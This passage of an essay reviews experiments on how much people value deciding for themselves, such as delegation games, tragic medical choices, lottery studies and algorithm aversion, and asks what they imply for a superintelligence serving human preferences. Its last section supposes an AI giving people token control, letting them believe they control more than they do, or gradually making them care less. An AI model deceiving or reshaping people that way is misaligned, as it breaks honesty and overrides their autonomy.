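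Distrust cannot explain this premium, because participants knew exactly what would happen if they lost the option, and no other person took over the decision. Korting also accounted for people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, which would make a 20 percent risk seem worse than it is. Careless answers are also unlikely to explain the premium, because she excluded another 137 people who had rushed, failed attention checks, given inconsistent answers or placed no value on the extra time.

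The reasons participants gave suggest a different explanation, that they overestimated how useful the option would be. Someone might insist on controlling their own air conditioner in case they badly need it one day, even though they have said that cooling is never worth more than $3 to them. This preference rests partly on a belief about outcomes, so a system that acted on what people would want if they knew more might discount it. Also, when participants lost the option, nobody else took it over, so the experiment may measure a wish to keep options open as much as a wish to decide for themselves.

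### Autonomy as a basic need

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory gives a reason to expect the same preference in voters, carpenters and care home residents. Deci and Ryan hold that autonomy is an innate need. If they are right, people should do worse without it, even if they don't ask for it or their culture doesn't value it. Critics object that autonomy is a Western ideal that matters less in countries where people put family or community first.

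Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) tested this objection in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, a meta-analysis of more than thirty samples from the United States and East Asia. Feeling autonomous correlated with well-being at a little under 0.5, which is large for this kind of research, and the correlation did not differ significantly between the two regions. This fits with Freundt and Herz's finding that the preference for choosing varies greatly between countries, because people may want autonomy to different degrees and still benefit from it about equally. A system that aimed at well-being, rather than only at satisfying preferences, would then have a reason to give autonomy even to people who don't much want it.

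The correlation does not show that autonomy makes people happy. Cheerful people may feel freer, and people with money and good health have more choices and more reasons to be happy. People also rate their own autonomy and well-being, so a good mood on the day can raise both answers.

Deci and Ryan call people autonomous when they endorse what they are doing and do not feel pressured into it. This is different from holding a decision right, and Deci and Ryan also distinguish it from independence, which means not relying on others. A climber who chooses to follow a guide's instructions all day can be fully autonomous. So could someone who asked a superintelligence to plan their week, but not someone who was given the same plan without asking and could not refuse it. The theory therefore supports letting people choose what to delegate more strongly than it supports having them make each decision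 themselves.

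## When people would rather someone else decided

People also gladly hand over decisions, as a climber does when hiring a guide. A system that aimed to satisfy preferences would have to respect that wish as much as the wish to decide. But one person may give up a decision reluctantly, because they expect a better result, while another may be relieved to lose it. Their behaviour looks the same, but only the relieved person would object to getting the decision back.

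### Giving up choice for better pay

*Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) tested how quickly people give up choice when it costs them money. In the study, 108 undergraduates played a game with four decks of cards. Each card was worth $1 to $9, and players earned the average value of the cards they drew. On some turns, a simulated manager let them pick the deck. On others, a different manager told them which deck to pick and, if they disobeyed, added "Always do as I say". The researchers told players that most people averaged $5, so that they would see anything lower as a loss.

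Participants then imagined playing again and chose between pairs of job offers. Each offer came with one of the two managers and a fixed payment, and the manager who allowed choice always paid less. When the difference was $1, 64 percent took the offer with choice. That fell to 36 percent at $2 and 7 percent at $8. Averaged over differences of $1 to $4, 30 percent kept choice when both offers were below $5, compared with 38 percent when both were above $5. DeCaro and colleagues think that a threat to people's finances draws their attention to the money and away from how they get it.

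Nobody in this experiment could lose money, and the gap between 30 and 38 percent has a simpler explanation. A dollar is a third of the better offer when someone chooses between $2 and $3, but only an eighth when they choose between $7 and $8. If the value of deciding is roughly proportional to the stakes, as the delegation game suggested, people should give up choice more readily at low pay whether or not they think of low pay as a loss.

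The job offers are also a rough measure of what choice is worth. They were imaginary, and some participants may have wanted to avoid a rude boss rather than keep a choice. But each offer fixed the payment, so picking a deck would have changed nothing, and people who want their choices to have an effect had little reason to pay to pick one.

Even so, the results fit the earlier experiments, in which the average person gave up roughly 8 to 17 percent to keep a decision. When participants were offered $6 with choice or $7 without it, a cost of 14 percent, 70 percent kept the choice. That share fell steeply as the cost rose further, as one would expect if most people care about choosing but will give up only a modest amount for it.

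The price may be much higher for other decisions. DeCaro and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Güth and Weck-Hannemann in which most people would not give up their right to vote for any amount of money. But even preferences about political freedom can weaken when people are afraid. DeCaro and colleagues also cite a US survey by Davis and Silver, which found that people who felt more threatened by terrorism were more willing to trade civil liberties for security.

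### Decisions that are painful to make

Some decisions are so painful that people might want someone else to make them, even if that person would decide no better. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died a few months earlier, after a decision to limit life support. The nine American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the ten French families.

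The American parents often spoke of guilt, and one said, "I felt I played a part in an execution". None of the French parents expressed guilt. One mother, whom the researchers call Nora, said she did not regret the decision to end her son's life because she had not made it. But parents in both countries had mixed feelings about who should decide. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, though they wished they had not had to make the final one. Some of the French parents were upset that the doctors had not asked them. Almost all the parents wanted to know what was going on.

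The American and French parents differed in other ways that could explain the guilt. For instance, American hospitals changed their medical teams more often, and French parents seemed to trust their doctors more. Botti and colleagues therefore asked 177 students at Cornell University to imagine being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Some students had to choose whether to continue treatment. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to withdraw treatment. The table compares this second group's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, with those of the students who chose withdrawal themselves.

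| | Parent decided | Doctors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 |
| Liked having this role | 1.60 | 6.54 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.74 | 4.76 |

Students who decided felt worse, although they were more confident that the decision was right. They hated deciding but had little wish to hand the decision to the doctors. Students who had no say liked being spared the decision, yet they were more inclined to swap than the students who decided. In two further experiments, students without a say rated their wish to swap at 5.94 and 6.78 on average, both above the middle of the scale.

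Botti and colleagues conclude that people are likely to be better off if someone takes tragic choices away from them. That seems reasonable if being better off means feeling less distress. But a system that satisfied preferences would have to account for the fact that most of these students did not want to lose the decision, however much it distressed them. How students feel when they imagine a death is also a poor guide to how bereaved parents feel, and there are too few interviews to show how many parents would have preferred not to choose.

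In other cases, people more clearly want to be rid of a choice. In an experiment by Beattie and colleagues (1994), described by DeCaro and colleagues, participants imagined that two sick children needed bone marrow and there was only enough for one. 82 percent preferred not to choose which child would die, and wanted something like a biological match to settle it. A parent deciding about Julie can at least see the decision as caring for her, but anyone choosing between two children has to act against one of them.

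Two other results from the Cornell experiments suggest how to make such decisions easier to bear. When the doctors withdrew treatment without mentioning the alternative, students felt as bad as those who had decided for themselves. So having the doctors decide helped only when people knew what the options had been. And when the doctors said they thought nothing else could be done, but still asked the parents to decide, students who decided felt no worse than those who did not. Nearly half of this change came from students without a say feeling worse, rather than from those who decided feeling better. Still, a superintelligence could make deciding somewhat easier by giving people a firm recommendation and leaving them the final say.

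### Passing on the blame

People may also want someone else to make a decision so that they aren't blamed for it. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied this motive in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In the main experiment, points could be split among four players in two ways: all four received 5 each, or two received 9 each and the other two received 1 each. One of the two players favoured by the unequal split started with the right to decide and could pass it to the other. Afterwards, one of the players who stood to lose from that split could spend a point to deduct up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

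Players who chose the unequal split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they passed the decision on and their partner chose the unequal split, they lost only 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Players seem to have expected this, since 17 percent passed the decision on when nobody could punish them and 56 percent did when somebody could. In a repeated version, players passed the decision on more often as they gained experience.

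Delegating was also the most profitable choice, so these players may still have valued deciding for themselves but had a strong practical reason not to. That reason would remain even if the other decider were perfectly competent and honest, because people can resent the right decision. A mayor might therefore gladly let a superintelligence decide which school to close.

This would work only if people blamed the system instead of the mayor. In another version of the experiment, players could delegate only to a computerised die with a known 40 percent chance of choosing the unequal split. When the die chose that split, the player who had used it lost 2.98 points, more than twice as much as a player who had delegated to a person. A superintelligence is more like a person than a die because it can weigh reasons, but people may still hold the mayor responsible for using it. If the mayor did avoid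 all blame, parents who wanted someone to answer for the school's closure would be dissatisfied.

### Children whose mothers chose for them

In these studies, people gave up a decision because it was burdensome or unpleasant. People may also be happy to let someone they feel close to make a pleasant choice for them. The best-known evidence is Iyengar and Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999). According to Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, one group of seven- to nine-year-olds picked a learning activity themselves, another did one their mothers had chosen, and a third did one the experimenter had chosen. Anglo-American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when their mothers had chosen.

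A second experiment used a computer maths game in which children could make trivial choices, such as the icon for their game piece. *What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) reports that European American children who made these choices enjoyed the subject more and attempted harder problems, but that the choices helped Asian American children much less. Hernandez and Iyengar think that people in some cultures see action as coming from the individual, while people in others see it as coming from a group they belong to. On this view, a child whose mother chooses the puzzle has not really lost control to somebody else.

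Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested a different explanation with Chinese children in Hong Kong. They thought the effect of choice depended on how close the children felt to the person who chose. In one experiment, 58 fifth graders did a word puzzle that they had either picked or believed their mothers had picked. On average, the children who had picked their own were more motivated (5.0 against 4.3 on a six-point scale). But among children who felt close to their mothers, it made no significant difference who had chosen. Bao and Lam found the same pattern when they replaced mothers with teachers, and when they asked children about after-school courses that the children or their mothers had really chosen.

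These results only partly support the original finding. Hong Kong children who felt close to their mothers were about equally motivated whether they or their mothers chose, whereas the Asian American children did best when their mothers chose. The Hong Kong children also found more words in puzzles they had picked themselves, whether or not they felt close to the adult. The samples were small, and in the puzzle experiments Bao and Lam assigned one whole class to each condition, so existing differences between the classes could have produced some of the effect.

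None of these researchers asked the children whether they wanted to choose. A child may work hard on a puzzle their mother chose and still have preferred to pick one. The studies therefore show that losing a choice sometimes doesn't harm motivation, but not that people don't want the choice. In a final study, Bao and Lam measured how far 99 children did their schoolwork for reasons they accepted as their own. This predicted the children's motivation regardless of how close they were to their teacher, which fits Deci and Ryan's view that people can be autonomous while following someone else's choice.

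In the original experiments, Asian American children responded much better to choices made by their mothers or classmates than to choices made by strangers. How people responded to a superintelligence's choices would depend a lot on whether they saw it as more like a mother or a stranger. They might see it as a stranger even if it were entirely trustworthy.

### Choosing not to choose

If people often prefer not to decide, making them decide can mean overruling them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also worked on the coloured-shapes experiment, makes this argument in his book *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). He points out that people have good reasons for declining to choose, such as being busy, knowing too little or not wanting the responsibility. Officials who force such people to choose for their own good are being paternalistic, just like officials who forbid a choice.

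A passenger who asks a taxi driver to take whichever route is best is using their authority over the journey to let the driver choose the route. If the driver insists that the passenger name the streets, the passenger makes more decisions, but the driver is not respecting their autonomy.

Sunstein accepts that there are sometimes good reasons to make people choose for themselves. Whoever would otherwise decide may be ignorant or self-interested, or people may need practice to choose well. A trustworthy superintelligence would be neither ignorant nor self-interested, so the main reason left would be practice. Russell gave this reason for not tying the child's shoelaces, but an adult may not want the practice.

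The argument implies that counting the decisions people still make is not enough to tell real deference from a token concession. A person who has handed over their diet, finances and medical care may still have full control if they did so deliberately and can take it all back, while another person living the same life may have none.

It is often hard to know whether someone has chosen not to choose. People keep default settings because they agree with them, because they never noticed them, or because changing them takes too much paperwork. A system that treated silence as permission could therefore decide almost anything for them. Delegation is also less clearly an exercise of autonomy when it is permanent, since a person who gives up all their future choices may later want to make them. So Sunstein's argument is strongest when people know what they are giving up, could easily have kept it,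 and can change their minds.

### What people hand over to AI

Recent evidence suggests that people are much happier to take advice from AI than to let it act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, recruited 121 adults in the United States and Britain. Each saw three AI advisors, which the researchers had tailored to the participant's answers on a questionnaire about values. After reading their advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, participants considered some new tasks and said which of the advisors they would use, if any. They refused all three this often:

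| Task | Would use no advisor |
|---|---|
| Consult it about a personal message, such as an apology | 11% |
| Consult it about a decision affecting others, such as screening job candidates | 13% |
| Let it draft advice to a friend, for the participant to check | 27% |
| Let it send a personal message | 37% |
| Let it make a decision affecting others | 40% |

Whether the AI would be consulted or would act mattered far more than the subject of the decision. For the same six tasks, refusals rose from 12 percent when the AI would be consulted to 38 percent when it would act. Participants were still willing to let one of the advisors act in about six out of ten cases, including some in which it would decide whom to consider for a job.

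Doubts about the AI's competence would also produce the increase from 12 to 38 percent, so the increase does not measure a wish for control. People can ignore bad advice, but if they let the advisor send an apology, they have to deal with the consequences. Participants had good reason to be careful because they had not seen how the advisors would handle the new tasks.

The drafting task is more revealing because participants could read and edit the draft before sending it. A bad draft would have wasted little more than their time, yet they still refused help in 27 percent of cases. Some may have thought that editing would be more trouble than writing. But a friend had asked for their advice, and many people would feel that they should give it themselves. This reason is like Scanlon's wish to choose the anniversary present himself, and it would remain even if the help were better written.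 The 27 percent figure cannot be compared directly with the rates for consulting and acting, because the tasks were different.

Participants also treated the advisors as more than a source of the right answer. When they chose whom to ask about the original dilemmas, their most common choice (40 percent) was an advisor that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They may have wanted help thinking the dilemmas through while they made up their own minds. This preference weakened when they chose an advisor for the new tasks.

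Doubts about competence cannot explain every refusal, because people in the coloured-shapes experiment often turned down a better algorithm even though they knew its success rate. But DeCaro and colleagues mention an experiment by Miller (1980) in which people preferred to give control to someone better at a task when mistakes led to painful shocks. If most people want both to decide for themselves and to avoid bad outcomes, they would give a superintelligence that proved its competence many of the decisions they now keep from AI, but not all.

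The advisor study was small and its tasks were hypothetical. What people say they would let an AI do may also change as they get used to AI. A better test would show participants how the AI had handled a task, let them judge the result, and then ask who should do that task. Someone who approved of the AI's message, for example, but still wanted to write their own would show a preference about who decides.

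### One rule for everyone

People differ too much for a single rule to suit them all. When choosing cost a dollar in the card game, 64 percent of participants still preferred to choose, and 36 percent preferred to let the manager decide. In the study of AI advisors, participants whose values leaned most heavily toward one side of each dilemma refused to let the AI draft their message 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those whose values were most evenly balanced.

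Sorting people by nationality would not solve the problem, because the children in Hong Kong differed depending on how they felt about their mothers. A single setting for each person would not solve it either, because someone may gladly let others do their taxes but insist on naming their own child.

The obvious solution is to ask people whether they want to decide. Sunstein suggests letting them choose between deciding for themselves and relying on a default, so that those who want to decide can, and the rest lose very little time. This seems right for most decisions, but people may also have preferences about being asked. Someone who values being left alone will not want a superintelligence to ask several hundred times a day whether they would like to make a decision. In the German experiment on the value of choice, the average person would have paid to avoid one additional choice.

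For the most painful decisions, just being asked to decide may cause harm. Botti and colleagues point out that handing a choice to a doctor is itself a decision, unlike never having had the choice. A parent who tells the doctors to decide about life support has still taken part in the decision and may feel guilty about it. Similarly, the players who delegated an unpopular decision escaped most of the blame but not all of it. Offering people a decision therefore can't satisfy those who would rather never have had it.

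A system could ask people in advance which kinds of decisions they would like to make. That would be kinder than asking at the bedside, but people may not know how they will feel until they are there. The system could instead predict who wants to be asked, as a tactful doctor tries to do. But the person would then have no say in who decides, and some of the French parents resented their doctors for leaving them out in this way.

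## Whether the wish for control rests on an illusion

A system that tried to work out who wants to decide for themselves would also have to judge whether that wish rests on a mistake. According to the argument from error, one of the arguments for a token concession, people want control mainly because they overestimate how much it benefits them, so a well-informed person would give it up.

People might overrate control because they already hold mistaken beliefs, such as too high an opinion of their own judgement. Or having control might create the mistake, as when people think a lottery ticket is more likely to win because they picked it. In that case, every choice people were given would renew the error that made them want to choose. Psychologists long thought that control has this effect, largely because of Ellen Langer's experiments.

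### Langer's lottery tickets

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as "expectancy of a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She thought people fall for it when a game of chance has features normally found in games of skill, and she named choice, competition, familiarity and involvement. A tennis player, for example, has good reason to choose a racket carefully and size up the opponent. In one of Langer's six studies, participants cut cards against someone who seemed either confident or nervous, which had no effect on their chance of winning.

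*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known study. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card, and the other 26 received cards from the experimenter that matched those picks. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

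In the sixth study, nobody picked a ticket. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 percent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning.

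Langer's sixth study is better evidence of an illusion than the asking prices are, because people who kept their ticket reduced their chance of winning, and because Langer also asked how confident they were. But the study tested involvement, so it shows that people become attached to a ticket they have been thinking about for days, not that they value making a decision.

### Skill cues or a rule of thumb

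The psychologist Suzanne Thompson and her colleagues proposed a rival explanation, a rule of thumb called the control heuristic. According to *Illusions of Control*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, people estimate how much control they have by considering whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and what they did. Clark and Wohl give the example of a lift whose "door close" button no longer works. Someone who wants the door to close, presses the button and sees the door close will probably feel that they closed it.

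The rule of inferring control from intended results works well for driving or cooking, but it misleads people when the outcome they want would often have happened anyway. If cues of skill cause the illusion of control, picking a lottery ticket should be enough to produce it, whereas people who follow this rule would have little basis for feeling in control until some results come in.

Langer and Jane Roth studied the effect of results, also in 1975. Participants predicted coin tosses, and those who were right more often at the start came to think they were better at it. This finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two from 2022 by Eben and colleagues in its entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance*. One reproduced the finding online, with a smaller effect than expected. The other had mixed results overall, but again found that people with early wins rated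 their predictive ability higher than people with early losses or a random sequence did.

Rating oneself a good predictor isn't quite an illusion of control, though. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* defines the illusion as overestimating how far the outcome of a game of chance depends on one's own actions. Someone who was right several times at the start may just remember being right more often than they were. Even if these participants felt in control, their early luck produced the feeling. Similarly, a person who overrates their own judgement after a run of good investments could learn from better evidence without wanting any less to choose investments.

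### Seventeen experiments on choosing

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested whether choosing alone produces the illusion. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. They had expected to confirm the effect.

In the first experiment, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if one of their numbers came up. They rated how likely they felt they were to win on a scale from 1 to 9. Choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. It made no difference whether participants chose before or after the computer had drawn the winning number. In another experiment, participants could bet any part of 50 cents on a single number. Those who chose their number and those who were given one both bet 21 cents on average. Klusowski and colleagues also tried a roulette wheel, odds that were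 hard to calculate and odds that nobody knew, and found no significant difference.

They then gave people real chocolates that looked identical. Participants who chose one neither expected to enjoy it more nor actually enjoyed it more than those who received one at random. Another 152 participants could choose a chocolate or let chance pick one, and 69 percent left it to chance. These people evidently placed little value on choosing for its own sake. But they could not tell the chocolates apart, so choosing one could not express a taste or a judgement the way choosing a picture for one's wall does.

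A study that finds no difference may have used a measure too crude to detect one, so Klusowski and colleagues checked whether their measures could detect real control. In one version of a lottery, every number had a 35 percent chance of winning, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. In another, the chances ranged from 10 percent for the number one to 60 percent for the number six, and participants knew this. There, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20. Similarly, when chocolates had labels, choosers expected to enjoy theirs much more than non-choosers did (7.84 against 6.04 on a nine-point scale). Without labels, the difference was not significant (6.37 against 6.19).

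The bets rule out a large illusion of control, such as one that would make a ticket seem four times as valuable, but not a small one. People who chose the best number raised their chance of winning by 25 percentage points over the average number, yet choosers as a group bet only 5 cents more. At that rate, an illusion that added three percentage points to people's perceived chance of winning would raise the average bet by less than a cent, and an experiment of this size would probably miss it.

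### Beliefs that people already had

A small difference did appear when Klusowski and colleagues asked for percentages. They showed participants identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar, and asked them how likely their own box was to have the money.

| Number of boxes | True chance | Average estimate by people who chose their box | Average estimate by people who received a box at random |
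|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| Three | 33.3% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| Four | 25% | 28.1% | 25.7% |

People who choose a box may give higher estimates of winning than people who are assigned one, even if choosing changes nobody's beliefs, so the difference need not be an illusion of control. Suppose money is hidden in one of three boxes. One person in five thinks a particular box, perhaps the middle one, has a 50 percent chance of holding it and the others 25 percent each. Everyone else correctly says one third. When people choose, those who believe in a lucky box pick it and say 50 percent, so the average estimate is 36.7 percent. When people receive a box at random, the believers get their lucky box only a third of the time, so the average is 33.3 percent.

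To tell these explanations apart, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the highest chance that each participant gave to any box. If choosing a box made it seem luckier, this number should be higher among people who had just chosen. In the last two experiments, each with about 600 participants, some people gave their estimates before anyone had selected a box, some after choosing one and some after receiving one. The highest estimates were, if anything, slightly lower after people had chosen. They averaged 38.4 percent in one experiment and 37.3 percent in the other, compared with 39.9 and 38.0 percent before a box was selected, and 39.7 and 40.6 percent after people had received one.

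Between 76 and 85 percent of participants in the earlier box experiments estimated their own box's chance exactly right. So a minority caused the whole difference, and they seem to have held their beliefs beforehand. Klusowski and colleagues do not know where the beliefs came from, but suggest superstition, past experience or distrust. Distrust would fit the three-box experiment. When participants had to estimate the chances of all three boxes, those who had received a box at random gave it only 30.4 percent, as if some suspected that the researchers had given them a losing box. Someone who suspects this has a practical reason to choose for themselves, which would disappear if they trusted whoever was choosing for them.

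*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 Americans to look for the source of the false beliefs. Among participants who had chosen a box, 22.0 percent gave the boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2 percent of those who had received one and 20.7 percent of those who answered beforehand. The data were 50 times more likely if choosing a box and receiving one had the same effect on these beliefs than if their effects differed.

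Superstition, however, strongly predicted who gave unequal chances. Monson and colleagues measured it by asking whether participants agreed, for example, that horoscopes are right too often to be a coincidence. People with more symptoms of problem gambling were also more likely to give unequal chances, but people who had merely gambled in the past year were not. The researchers asked for only one guess about a dollar, so the study can't rule out an illusion that builds up over an evening at a casino.

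Some evidence points the other way. In *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), Wohl and Enzle found that choosing in a game of chance made people feel luckier and more likely to win. Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues refuted a straw man. Real lottery players pick family birthdays, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they think that sequence is unlikely to come up, so their choices also follow from beliefs they already hold. Clark and Wohl think choice is one of several things that can strengthen a belief that the game involves more than chance.

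This disagreement matters less for the argument from error than for treating gamblers, because both sides agree that some people hold false beliefs about chance and like to act on them. In *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, Sloof and von Siemens (2014) let people pay for the right to choose between two tasks, though participants had no information that could help them choose. Participants offered more for this right if they believed it would help them get the task they preferred. Such people would presumably pay less if they understood the odds. But the experiment did not vary these beliefs, so people who already wanted to choose may have convinced themselves that choosing would help.

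Higher stakes also seem to affect the illusion and the wish to decide in opposite ways, which suggests that the illusion doesn't explain the wish. Klusowski and colleagues kept their prizes small because Dunn and Wilson (1990) had suggested that the illusion is more common with 50 cents at stake than with $5. In the delegation game of Bartling and colleagues, however, people valued deciding more when the stakes were higher, and those more prone to the illusion did not value it more than others did.

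### Why people keep a ticket they picked

If choosing creates no illusion, something else must explain Langer's asking prices. Ownership can't explain them, because both groups owned their tickets. Klusowski and colleagues suggest that participants may have picked a player they liked and wanted to keep the card. They also suggest that participants may have wanted to avoid regret, since people tend to blame themselves more for something they actively did, and someone who picked a ticket and sold it would feel terrible if it won. Clark and Wohl add that people may value a win more when they feel they brought it about.

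If participants simply liked the card, a system that knew their favourite player could give them that card, and choosing would have no value of its own. Fear of regret would not disappear when people learned the true odds, because they could still imagine the ticket winning. But it is mainly a reason to let people keep a decision they have already made, because someone who has never picked a ticket has no particular ticket to regret selling. On this account, reversing a person's choice of school would be worse than never offering the choice, even if the person ended up at the same school either way.

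The pleasure of bringing about a win is closer to a wish to decide, and it requires that the choice have an effect. People may also enjoy choosing for its own sake. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) mentions an experiment by Li (2011) in which participants preferred a lottery where they chose the numbers. They recognised that their chance of winning was the same, so their preference cannot rest on an illusion about the odds.

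Klusowski and colleagues conclude that choice "simply enables people to get what they want". This would support the argument from error, because a superintelligence could get people the same things more reliably. But apart from the option to let chance pick a chocolate, the experiments measured what people expected from choosing, not how much they wanted to choose. Someone may know that picking their own numbers won't help and still want to pick them.

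### What is left after correcting for overconfidence

Outside lotteries, people mostly overrate their own ability. A better test of the argument from error would therefore remove overconfidence from people's choices and measure how much of their reluctance to delegate remains.

In the published results of the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues, participants bet on themselves 14.9 percentage points more often than accurate beliefs would have justified. Overconfidence explains 6.4 of those points, or 43 percent, and a preference for relying on oneself explains the other 57 percent. In the 2012 draft, Owens and colleagues attributed two thirds of a smaller excess to overconfidence and one third to preference.

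One reason for the range may be how participants made their choices. In the draft's main results, people saw their two estimates side by side as they placed each bet. Owens and colleagues thought this discouraged them from betting on themselves, because the screen made it obvious that they would be giving up money. They therefore had another 22 participants bet without estimating anything, who bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time. Combining these bets with the other participants' estimates raises the share due to preference to 58 percent. However, the 22 saw the actual questions while betting and may have felt more confident than the other participants had, in which case some of that 58 percent is due to overconfidence.

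The control premium of 8 to 15 percent already excludes overconfidence, so cutting it by half or two thirds would correct for overconfidence twice. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the premium did include overconfidence, and about four fifths of the premium remained after the correction.

Benoît and colleagues think that even these calculations exaggerate people's errors, because the wish for control also affects the usual way of measuring beliefs. In this method, which Owens and colleagues also used, a participant states their chance of success at a task, and the computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is no higher than the stated chance, the participant wins the prize only if they succeed at the task. If it is higher, they instead enter a lottery with that percentage chance of winning.

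Someone who cares only about money should tell the truth. If they really have a 50 percent chance but say 60, the computer may draw 55 and make them rely on themselves when the lottery would have been better. But a person who enjoys winning through their own performance may accept that loss. Suppose that winning this way is worth a fraction *c* more to them than winning the same prize by luck. They should then prefer to rely on themselves until the lottery's odds are 1 + *c* times as good as their own:

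*best answer = true belief × (1 + c)*

Benoît and colleagues measured this effect with a new method in which participants chose between betting on themselves at one task and at another. Both bets depended on their own performance, so they had no reason to exaggerate. On average, participants put their chance of finishing in the top half at 54 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent that would be accurate for the group. With the usual method, they overstated their beliefs by 18 percent. In the formula, that makes *c* 0.18, so a person who believes they have a 50 percent chance would say 59 percent.

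At least 68 percent of what researchers would normally have called overconfidence was therefore deliberate. If the same proportion held in the quiz experiment, only about 2 of the 6.4 points would be genuine overconfidence, and preference would explain nearly 13 of the 14.9 points. That is a rough upper estimate, because the 68 percent includes other motives, such as the pleasure of flattering oneself, and participants in the quiz may have exaggerated their partner's chances too.

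Most of what remains may not be a wish to decide. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues sometimes had participants bet that they had done badly on a quiz. Participants disliked these bets, even though the prize still depended on their own performance. They wanted to bet on doing well, not just on themselves. Benoît and colleagues also cite Heath and Tversky (1991), who found that in subjects where people felt competent, they preferred betting on their own answers to an equally good random bet. So people may prefer to bet on themselves partly because they enjoy being good at something.

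People might lose that satisfaction if a superintelligence were better than them at everything. But people still enjoy winning at chess even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. Their enjoyment doesn't depend on believing they play better than a machine, so learning the truth about their ability would not remove it.

Other errors might still inflate the preference. People in Korting's experiment seemed to overestimate how useful an option would be, and discussion may have corrected other mistakes in the study of teams.

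Even a preference that involves no error can lead to different choices once people know the facts. Suppose someone thinks they have a 60 percent chance of answering a $20 question correctly, the same as their partner, but their real chance is 50 percent. Betting on themselves seems to cost nothing, so they do it. Once they learn their real chance, they know that it costs them $2 on average. The average participant, who would give up about $1.19 to rely on themselves, would now bet on the partner, but someone who would give up $3 would still bet on themselves. The argument from error is therefore right that many of the decisions people keep depend on mistakes, but it doesn't show that people who knew the facts would stop wanting to decide for themselves.

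## Whether small control, apparent control or changed wishes would be enough

If people would still want to decide once they knew the facts, a preference-satisfying superintelligence would have to respond to that wish, but it might not have to give up much control. It could give people a little control, let them believe they had more than they did (as when a toddler is handed an unplugged game controller), or gradually make them care less about having any. Each of these might stop people complaining without giving them what they want.

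### A little control over a forecast

People often refuse to rely on a forecasting model once they know it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept such a model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted the percentile scores of 20 real high school students on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could make their own forecasts or use those of a statistical model that had the same facts. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more for accurate forecasts.

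In the first experiment, with 288 participants, only 32 percent chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73 percent did. The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest possible adjustment | Chose the model |
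|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The option to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles attracted nearly as many people as the option to adjust them by up to 10, even though 2 percentiles can do little about a typical error of 17.5. Participants given the smaller option moved each forecast by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each participant a method for the first ten forecasts. People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept them unchanged. The researchers also repeated the basic finding with a different forecasting task, and with another person's forecasts in place of the model's. When participants could adjust the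 forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who relied on the other person rose from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who relied on an algorithm rose by about as much, from 46 to 69 percent.

These results support the premise that a little real control is enough for many people. They also suggest that this control reduces accuracy very little. When participants in the third experiment chose a method for ten more forecasts, those who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average. Those who used the model unchanged did no better (18.2), and those who relied on themselves did much worse (24.5).

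Still, many people preferred their own forecasts even when they could slightly adjust the model's. In the second experiment, 53 percent rejected the fixed model and 32 percent rejected the one they could adjust by 2 percentiles. If the groups were otherwise alike, being able to adjust the model would have changed the choice of about two fifths of the people who rejected the fixed one.

The apparent indifference to the size of the adjustment may also be misleading, because each participant saw only one limit, and it is hard to judge whether 2 percentiles is a lot without something to compare it with. A better test would ask people who can adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles how much they would pay to remove the limit. If a little control satisfied them, they would pay nothing.

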